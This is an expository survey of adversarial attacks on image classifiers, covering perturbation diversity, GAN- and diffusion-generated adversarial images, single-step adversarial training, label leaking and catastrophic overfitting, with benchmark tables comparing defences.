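The first fully connected network had more than 200 adversarial directions for the most vulnerable digits. An image can have dozens of independent perturbations that fool the network, and nearly all of their combinations fool it too. But the perturbation budget was large enough for people to see the changes easily. An L2 norm of 5 on a 784-pixel digit is a root-mean-square change of about 46 grey levels. The number of directions grows with the square of the budget, so halving the budget would leave about a quarter of them, or around 11 on average for the fully connected network. All the directions also lean towards the same gradient, so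 the count overstates how independent they are.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports a similar count for photographs. For each of 500 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly, the researchers looked for up to 100 perpendicular perturbations, with max-norm budgets of 4 to 16 grey levels. They found more than 50 for 30% of the photographs.

These directions are numerous but make up a small part of the space. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) examines attackers who can change an image only within a fixed subspace. Adversarial examples were hard to find, even with a large ε, when the subspace had few dimensions compared with the image. A few dozen directions chosen with the gradient are therefore much more useful to an attacker than a few dozen fixed beforehand.

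Iterated attacks can reach more of the available perturbations than FGSM because they can start at random points. Mądry and colleagues found widely separated solutions this way. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) proposes choosing starting points that differ in their effect on the network's outputs. The attacker gives each class score a random weight and first moves the image in the direction that raises the weighted sum. Different weights push the image towards different wrong answers, whereas random changes to the pixels may hardly affect the outputs.

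### A few favourite wrong labels

Varied perturbations can still lead to the same wrong labels. For the universal perturbation on GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its altered photographs received. The arrows formed separate groups, and in each group most pointed to a single label. The method did not target these dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels take up large regions of the space of possible images, which makes them easy to reach from many starting points.

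*NAG* tries to increase both kinds of variety at once. Mopuri and colleagues train a generator, a network that turns ten random numbers into a universal perturbation of up to 10 grey levels. One part of its training loss penalizes perturbations that leave the original label unchanged. The other rewards pairs of perturbations that make the attacked network produce different outputs when added to the same photograph.

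One measure of variety is the number of labels that account for 95% of a network's predictions on the 50,000 validation photographs. A classifier that made no mistakes would need 950 of the 1,000 labels. Against the network VGG-F, the generator's perturbations spread the predictions over 257 labels, compared with 173 for the earlier universal perturbation. The 257 figure comes from averaging over ten perturbations. If the 173 figure comes from only one, the averaging itself could account for some of the extra labels.

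Variety also had a price. The next table shows how the results on ResNet-50 changed with the weight that Mopuri and colleagues gave to the reward for variety:

| Weight of the variety reward | Photographs whose label changed | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

An attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each image can choose which wrong label the model gives. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, point out that FGSM and its raw-gradient version together give only two adversarial examples per image. Their "hot/cold" method gives one for each target class. It takes the pre-softmax class scores, keeps a positive value for the target (the "hot" class), makes the value for the current class negative ("cold"), and sets the others to zero. Backpropagating these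 values to the pixels gives a direction that adds features of the target and removes features of the current class. The attacker then searches along this direction for the smallest change that alters the label.

Rozsa and colleagues applied the method to 15 photographs from each ImageNet class, with 20 targets per photograph. Of the 300,000 results, they kept about 250,000, or almost 17 per photograph, that were very similar to the originals by a version of SSIM that first aligns the two images. ResNet-152 classified a perturbed goldfish image as a "bee" or a "cock", depending on the target. Many of the perturbations also had visible structure instead of looking like random noise. The lack of variety in patterns and labels is therefore a weakness of particular attacks, above all plain FGSM, but the 250,000 images still show only the 15,000 original scenes.

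Baluja and Fischer found that training a network to produce the examples doesn't ensure variety either. They trained each network to alter photographs so that an ImageNet classifier would assign them to one chosen class, such as "soccer ball". Networks that only added a perturbation tended to add nearly the same one to every photograph, in the same place. One drew a faint piece of a soccer ball in the lower left corner each time. Networks that redrew the whole photograph made different changes to different scenes. One put orange dots on a dog's face to produce "volcano", and another darkened the lines on a runway to produce "zebra".

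### Adversarial examples without a clean image

Song and colleagues removed the limit on content by generating the whole image with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, while a second network, trained against it, learns to distinguish these from real ones. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) Their version, AC-GAN, also takes a label as input, so the user can request a 3 or a 7, and includes an auxiliary classifier that checks whether the image shows the requested class.

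To find an image that people would call a 3 but the attacked classifier calls a 7, the attacker draws a random list of numbers z⁰ and asks the generator for a 3. The attacker then adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to minimize a loss with three parts:

- The first part falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in "7".
- The second part penalizes any number that moves too far from its starting value in z⁰.
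- The third part falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in "3".

The second part keeps the generated images varied. Without it, the search might end at the same image for each class wherever it started. An optional step adds a small perturbation to the generated image. If the generator could only return images from the test set, the attack with this step would be an ordinary one such as FGSM or PGD.

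Song and colleagues had no clean image to take the true label from, so they had five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label each image and used the majority answer. The workers could also answer that an image wasn't legitimate or belonged to no class. On real MNIST digits, the majority gave the right label 99.6% of the time.

The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given share of the images, no perturbation within a stated budget can cause an error. At ε = 0.1, the proofs limited the success rate of perturbation-based attacks to at most 35.0% for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit, and the attacked classifier got all of them wrong. People gave the intended label to 86.6%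 of the images made against the first classifier and 88.8% of those made against the second. These results don't contradict the proofs, which cover only images close to the clean ones.

The rates were above 80% for every digit except 1, for which people confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3%. A 1 has so little structure that a small change in shape may make it unrecognizable.

Song and colleagues then attacked networks adversarially trained with PGD. The datasets were SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA, which contains faces that the network had to classify as female or male.

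| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Success of PGD | Success of generated images | Success with added perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

PGD could change pixel values by up to 0.3 on MNIST and by up to 0.03 on SVHN and the third dataset. The added perturbations had the same limits and helped only on SVHN.

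PGD can also beat the certified defences if the allowed perturbation is large enough, but then the changes become obvious. Song and colleagues raised ε to 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other, and PGD succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time. They then showed people an adversarial image next to an unmodified digit and asked which one was artificial, a test in which guessing would be right half the time.

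| Attacked classifier | PGD images spotted | Generated images spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated digits were harder to spot, but at these success rates people still recognized more than three quarters of them.

Most of the generated images were also specific to the network they were made for. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the MNIST images that had fooled the adversarially trained network and whose labels people had confirmed. An ordinarily trained network with the same architecture classified 95.1% correctly. The classifier by Raghunathan and colleagues was the most affected, at 77.1%. With added perturbations, the lowest accuracy was 63.0%, for the classifier by Kolter and Wong. Images with new content therefore don't necessarily expose weaknesses that many classifiers share.

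### Why the success rates aren't comparable

Tsai trained a GAN whose generator had a second loss for misleading a fixed classifier, then tested it on an adversarially trained network from a public MNIST challenge. The generated digits succeeded 64.20% of the time, compared with 3.64% for FGSM.

Several differences besides variety contribute to this gap. The challenge limited perturbations to ε = 0.3, but that limit can't apply to generated images because they have no clean version to compare with. Tsai acknowledges that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair. FGSM is also a weak attack to compare against here, since PGD with 50 random starts reached a success rate of 10.38%. On the equivalent CIFAR-10 challenge, the generated images succeeded 61.90% of the time, compared with 52.94% for PGD and 44.45% for FGSM.

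The percentages also measure different things. FGSM has to attack every image in a fixed test set, including the hardest to change, so its success rate measures the share of them that are vulnerable. An attacker with a generator can choose which images to make and discard the failures. In the test against certified defences, Song and colleagues counted only images that already fooled the classifier, and their rate measures how often people agreed with the intended label. A classifier could therefore classify almost every image correctly in practice and still have a rate of 86.6% by this measure.

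Tsai's rate has the opposite weakness, because it is based only on the classifier's answers, with no human check of what the images show. If the generator is asked for a 1 that the classifier will call a 2, and it draws something that looks like a 2, the attack counts as a success even though the classifier's answer is reasonable. Tsai saw this happen in an early version, where extra marks on 1s and 7s made them look more like the target, 2. Tsai reduced the problem by counting the second loss only for images that had not yet fooled the classifier, and printed 100 of the final digits so that readers could judge for themselves.

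### What it costs to leave the clean image behind

An attacker who makes a small perturbation to a clean image can reuse its label, but a generated image has only the label the attacker asked for, which may be wrong. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) measured how often this happens. They took a GAN that already produced realistic digits and trained it further with an added reward for fooling one of the certified MNIST classifiers. In the untargeted version, people confirmed the intended label for 80% of the results. Before this extra training, the GAN also produced some images that the classifier got wrong, but people confirmed the intended label for only 66% of those. In the rest, the generator had probably drawn the wrong thing or something unrecognizable.

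Checking labels by hand is slow, and it is expensive enough that Dunn and colleagues did it for only one of the five classifiers they attacked. Someone who needs a million adversarial examples can label them automatically if they are made with small perturbations, but would have to accept some wrong labels if they are generated.

Generated images also tend to look worse as they get better at fooling the classifier. When Dunn and colleagues trained a generator from scratch to make images that were realistic and fooled the classifier, the gradients for the two goals came to point in almost opposite directions. Starting with an already trained GAN reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. People asked to find the one generated digit among ten succeeded about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the targeted attacks on ImageNet, the Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality,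 typically dropped from 70 to 12.

"Unrestricted" adversarial examples can also be closer to existing images than the name suggests. Dunn and colleagues picked ten generated digits that looked similar to the training set and searched for the closest training image to each. The smallest max-norm distance was 0.838, far above the usual budget of 0.1, but the smallest L2 distance was 3.28, below the budget of 5 that Tramèr and colleagues allowed for perturbations. Whether such a digit counts as new therefore depends on the norm and the budget.

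Diffusion models, which start with pure noise and remove it in many small steps, can produce better images than GANs. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, use one that takes a label as input and don't need to retrain it. After each of its steps, they move the unfinished image slightly in the direction that raises the attacked classifier's confidence in the wrong label:

x* = x + σ² · s · ∇ₓ log p(y_target | x).

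Here σ² is the amount of noise that the model adds at that step, and s sets the strength of the attack. The method also uses the classifier's response to the finished image to adjust the initial noise, then generates the image again. Spreading the attack over many steps avoids a single large change, which works badly with GANs.

*AdvDiff* compares its attack with two others on ResNet-50, using ImageNet classes. The first, AutoAttack, could change each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels. The second, a GAN attack, applies the method of Song and colleagues to BigGAN, a larger generator. DiffPure is a defence that tries to remove perturbations with a diffusion model before classification.

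| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 56.2% | 22.2% | 0.5 |
| GAN attack | 96.8% | 81.5% | 40.1% | 11.2 |
| *AdvDiff* | 99.8% | 92.4% | 41.6% | 9.2 |

An untargeted version of *AdvDiff* reached a 75.2% success rate against DiffPure, but with lower image quality. These rates, like Tsai's, depend only on the classifier's predictions. Dai and colleagues warn that GAN attacks often produce "flipped-label" images, which actually show the target class, and that these can't be identified from a success rate. Based on sample images and automatic quality scores, they report that *AdvDiff* rarely produces them.

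One of these scores, recall, estimates how much of the variety in real photographs a generator covers, with 1 as the maximum. BigGAN scored 0.21 before any attack, compared with 0.73 for the diffusion model. Attacks that use a generator are therefore limited by the range of images it can produce instead of by a test set, and that range can be narrow. Using BigGAN for the attack raised its recall to 0.35, but Dai and colleagues attribute increases of this kind to flipped labels. Dunn and colleagues found a different kind of gap, in that their generators never produced an image meant to be a 0 that the classifier labeled a 1.

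The comparison with AutoAttack also helps separate the effect of varied content from the effect of larger changes. Dai and colleagues gave AutoAttack clean images generated by the same diffusion model, so both attacks drew on the same range of content. *AdvDiff* still had a success rate of 92.4% against the adversarially trained network, compared with 56.2% for AutoAttack, most likely because it could change an image by more than 8 grey levels. High success rates for generated images are therefore weak evidence that varied content causes a defence to fail. A better test would give both attacks the same content and the same freedom to change it, and have people check every label.

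## What a model learns from training on single-step examples

FGSM is fast enough to attack every image in every round of training, so engineers can train a network on the resulting images to make it more robust. The first results were encouraging, but a network trained this way can make FGSM ineffective while remaining just as easy to fool with other attacks.

### The 2014 training objective

Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on each clean image with the loss on its FGSM version:

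J̃(θ, x, y) = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

They set α to 0.5, so both parts count equally, and didn't try other values.

For a two-class logistic classifier, FGSM lowers the correct class's score s by ε‖w‖₁, so the second part, the loss on the altered image, is exactly ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − s)). In the earlier worked example, s was 3 and ε‖w‖₁ was 3.92, so training treats the image as if its score were −0.92. The loss falls if the score rises or the weights shrink. An ordinary L1 penalty also shrinks the weights, but it keeps doing so however high s is, while this effect fades once s is well above ε‖w‖₁. FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the ε limit for this classifier, so a low loss on FGSM images means the classifier is robust to other perturbations within that limit. For a deep network, FGSM isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so a low loss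 may not mean the network is robust.

On MNIST, adversarial training lowered a maxout network's clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of 10 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. A larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. The error rate on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%.

Training on random noise instead of adversarial examples gave the MNIST networks almost no protection. Kurakin and colleagues found the same on ImageNet. After training on perturbations with random signs, Inception v3 correctly classified 35.0% of FGSM images with a perturbation size of 8 grey levels, compared with 37.9% for a network trained without perturbations.

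One of the 2014 results already suggested that the attack was weak. FGSM examples computed on the original maxout network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on batches in which half of the images were adversarial. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of FGSM images perturbed by up to 8 grey levels, so the perturbation was making images easier to classify.

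FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label, an effect called label leaking. With a two-class linear classifier, for example, FGSM subtracts the same pattern from every image of one class and adds it to every image of the other. A deep network trained on such images could learn to recognize the pattern instead of the object.

The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. After training and testing with single-step perturbations aimed at the least likely class, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on images perturbed by 8 grey levels. The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against using the true label in single-step tests of robustness. They also found the effect in the MNIST network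 from 2014, but it affected at most 79 of the 10,000 test digits, too few for anyone to have noticed.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation, reporting label leaking even when the attack had no access to the true labels. It suggests that a small step in the FGSM direction can lower the loss of a network trained on single-step examples rather than raise it, in which case the network doesn't need to recognize a pattern.

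### Networks that weaken the attack

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes a degenerate solution that training on single-step examples can produce. The loss curves so sharply that a single step misses the harmful perturbations, so the training loss can be low even though the model isn't robust.

The paper tested the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on perturbations aimed at the least likely class. Label leaking can't explain this network's apparent robustness, since the attack didn't use the true label. Training had reduced the average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient had grown, which rules out a flat loss around the images as the reason the attack failed.

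Adding a random step to the attack exposed the problem. At a budget of 16 grey levels, the ordinary single-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6%. Moving each pixel value 8 levels up or down at random before taking a gradient step of 8 levels raised the error rate to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient.

Perturbations computed on the trained network were also less effective against other networks, so training had weakened the attack itself. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v3.

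The proposed remedy adds training examples with perturbations computed on other networks. Those networks' weights stay fixed, so the network in training can't weaken the perturbations. The highest error rate under any of 20 transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%. Adding another source network lowered it only to 33.4%, and the paper concludes that separating the attack from the network in training matters more than the diversity of the examples. Iterated white-box attacks still defeated the resulting networks.

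### Catastrophic overfitting

During single-step training, a model's accuracy against PGD can suddenly drop to almost zero, often within one epoch (a pass through the training set), while its accuracy against FGSM stays high or rises. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure "catastrophic overfitting".

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8 grey levels, and its accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights more often, and found that the steepest part of the fall took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

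The collapse seems to happen as follows:

1. Early in training, the loss is close to linear around each image. FGSM finds strong perturbations, and training on them also gives some protection against PGD.
2. Training checks only the one point that FGSM reaches for each image. The weights can change so that the loss rises along the way and falls again before that point.
3. FGSM now steps over the peak and produces an easy image. Sometimes the loss is even lower than on the clean image.
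4. Training on these easy images no longer teaches the network to resist harmful perturbations, but PGD can still find them with smaller steps.

In the earlier example of an overshooting step, the loss changes by 2η − 25η², which peaks at η = 0.04. A network that trains only on the point at η = 0.1 gets no signal to lower that peak.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found evidence of such peaks in a CIFAR-10 network that had collapsed. They had trained it with FGSM at 8 grey levels and then tested it at other budgets, along with a network trained on PGD examples:

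| Test budget in grey levels | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.2% | 0.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| 9 | 58.1% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| 13 | 49.3% | 0.1% | 40.7% | 30.3% |
| 17 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |

Under FGSM, the FGSM-trained network was far more accurate against perturbations of 5 grey levels than against perturbations of 3, which shows that the attack was failing. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation grew, as expected.

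Pan's measurements help explain why training doesn't repair the damage. Pan moved the weights gradually from a running average of earlier weights to their current values. After the collapse, this path destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so minimizing the loss did little to push the weights back. This is a better explanation of why the collapse lasts than of why the loss surface bends in the first place.

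### Is the cause too little variety or too much curvature?

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to the narrow range of perturbations used in training. They build on work by Kim, Lee and Lee, among others, which linked the collapse to a highly distorted loss surface. They call the problem "epsilon overfitting", because the network learns to handle perturbations of a particular size and fails on others. Kurakin and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2016: networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that ε.

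An experiment by Wong and colleagues supports this view. They started each FGSM step from a random point within a budget of 8 grey levels and clipped the result to that budget. The trained network was 46.06% accurate under PGD when the step was 10 grey levels, and 0.00% accurate when it was 16. The 16-level step always takes a pixel value to the edge of the budget, so every value changes by exactly 8 grey levels. With the 10-level step, only about 63% of the values reach the edge, and the rest change by less. But the longer step is also more likely to overshoot a peak, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

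Other results show that varying the single-step examples isn't enough to protect a network from iterated attacks. Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε of up to 16 grey levels for each training image, but iterated attacks still defeated their network. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, an MNIST network trained on single-step examples with a random start was more than 90% accurate against the same attack but only 18.0% against PGD.

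Curvature is the more direct cause. If the gradient were constant across the perturbation budget, FGSM would find the worst perturbation, and the network couldn't resist FGSM without also resisting every other perturbation in the budget. Curvature is also an early warning sign. In one of Teymourian and colleagues' training runs, the gradients before and after the FGSM step began to diverge around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The narrow variety of training perturbations helps explain why training allows the curvature to develop, because most of the budget goes unchecked.

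"Abnormal" examples, whose loss falls after the attack, may be another warning sign, but researchers disagree about when they appear. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few appear before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues found that their number starts to rise only after the two accuracies have separated. Both can be true if a few exist early on and their number grows later.

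*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. This account resembles Kurakin and colleagues' explanation of label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share, though this may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

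### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is the random start that Wong and colleagues used. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, it raised accuracy against PGD attacks from 0.00% to 44.01%, and training still took about 12 minutes. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked almost as well, at 42.37%, so the start doesn't have to be random. PGD training with the same general speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%.

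N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues, uses stronger noise and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. With its usual settings, the noise changes each pixel value by up to 2ε before an FGSM step of ε. Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, the average total change is 1.25ε, compared with 0.75ε for a clipped random start with the same step, so weaker perturbations can't explain N-FGSM's success.

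Gradient alignment (GradAlign), by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty to the training loss when the input gradients at neighbouring points differ, which directly discourages curvature.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18 architecture, 100 epochs of training and a budget of 8 grey levels:

| Training method | What it changes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
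|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| Random start | Starting point | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | Starting point and total size | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | Training loss | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | Label information used in training | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | Number of steps | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM does surprisingly well here because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, usually from before any collapse. They also averaged the weights over time. The PGD row uses averaging too; without it, PGD training reached only 44.3%. Some claims that fast methods beat PGD compare them with PGD training without averaging.

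GradAlign took three times as long to train as N-FGSM and gave almost the same robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, it took even longer than PGD training. Random starts took little computation but gave unreliable results, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points over three runs.

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, adjusts the step size to the curvature. It compares the gradient g before the FGSM step with the gradient g′ after it:

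v = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁.

If the gradient hasn't changed, v is 1. A lower value means the loss is levelling off or falling. The next step size is α₀ / (1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε, where α₀ is a constant and v is a running average over batches. In the example with a loss change of 2η − 25η², the derivative is 2 at the start and −3 after a step of 0.1, so v is −1.5. Using the step of 0.1 as α₀ gives 0.1 / 2.5 = 0.04, which is exactly where the loss peaks. In a real network the formula only estimates the peak, and SORA fixes α₀ at 0.02. For each pixel value, it then draws a random step between zero and the calculated size. Training already computes almost everything needed for g′, so the method adds very little computation.

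Teymourian and colleagues report these accuracies under AutoAttack at 8 grey levels. WideResNet-28 is a larger network than PreActResNet-18, and PathMNIST is a collection of small medical images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Random start | 42.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 43.6% | 0.8% |
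| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 45.0% | 35.5% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 42.3% | 42.7% | 40.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.2% | 47.2% | 50.7% |

SORA and N-FGSM are practically tied on CIFAR-10, where SORA used its maximum step size for almost all of training, so measuring the curvature made little difference. On PathMNIST, SORA was the only one of these single-step methods that didn't collapse. But two-step PGD did even better, and it needs only three forward and backward passes per batch instead of two.

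N-FGSM could also do much better on PathMNIST with half the usual step size, reaching 37.1% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. The same setting lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. Training several networks to find the right step size uses up much of the time that a single-step method saves.

In SORA's experiments on PathMNIST, adapting the step size to the curvature mattered more than varying it at random. Removing the random step sizes lowered accuracy under PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the curvature-based step size lowered it to 17.2%. Training still used random starts in both cases, so these results don't show that variety is useless.

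Pan instead proposes resetting the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than 8 percentage points. Combined with a training loss that penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, this reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in about half the time of PGD training. Only one of the four runs needed a reset. The method doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

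### Other kinds of perturbation

Even successful adversarial training protects mainly against the perturbations it uses. The PGD-trained network in the earlier table was 45.9% accurate at 9 grey levels, close to the maximum used in its training, but only 17.0% accurate at 17 grey levels.

Changing the norm also changes which images an attacker can make. A common L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads this evenly over all 3,072 values can change each by about 2.3 grey levels, well within a max-norm budget of 8. But the same L2 budget also lets the attacker change just 20 values by about 29 grey levels each, which is more than any perturbation used to train a network with that max-norm budget.

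Rotations and colour shifts can go much further outside the budget, as Sharif and colleagues showed with slightly rotated photographs. Making a whole photograph slightly redder, by 20 grey levels, also exceeds a budget of 8. Training within that budget therefore gives no guarantee against either change.

On MNIST, turning every pixel back to pure black or white removes FGSM's changes, but it doesn't protect against a rotated digit or a few pixels that an attacker has flipped completely. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* notes that even the strong guarantees available for MNIST don't extend to attacks that the training didn't consider. For example, digits generated by Song and colleagues fooled an adversarially trained network far more often than PGD did.

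Some robustness may still carry over to perturbations not used in training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, cites two 2019 studies on robustness to unseen perturbations as a reason to keep studying norm-limited attacks. How much carries over probably depends on how similar the new perturbation is to the ones used in training.

### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network, which had trained on extra data, was 91.10% accurate on clean images and 65.87% accurate when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. The best network without extra data was 85.29% accurate on clean images and 57.14% accurate under attack. An ordinary network was 94.78% accurate on clean images and 0.00% accurate under attack.

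Robust accuracy has since passed 70%. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page of benchmark results, lists 71.1% for a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues at the same budget. The page tracks only three results, so the record may be higher, and it gives no clean accuracy. Pan and Yao warn that the leading networks train on hundreds of millions of generated images, some of which may closely resemble the test images and make the networks look more robust than they are.

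Robustness is harder to achieve on ImageNet. In 2020, Wong and colleagues spent 12 hours training an ImageNet classifier that was 43% accurate under PGD, but the perturbations were limited to only 2 grey levels. With a limit of 8 grey levels, SORA was 18.56% accurate under AutoAttack and 57.26% accurate on clean images, on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Both results come from fast training methods, so larger networks with more training may do considerably better.

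People are much less sensitive than networks to perturbations aimed at networks. Sharif and colleagues found that people were about as accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images as the leading network of 2020, and were still right 79% of the time when the images were perturbed by up to 25.5 grey levels. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments, the PGD-trained network's accuracy had already fallen to 17.0% at 17 grey levels.

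The comparison favours people, because the attacker computed those perturbations to fool a network. People did much worse when Sharif and colleagues designed perturbations to fool them too. Nobody can compute an input gradient for a human brain, so we don't know how large a gap would remain under equally strong attacks.
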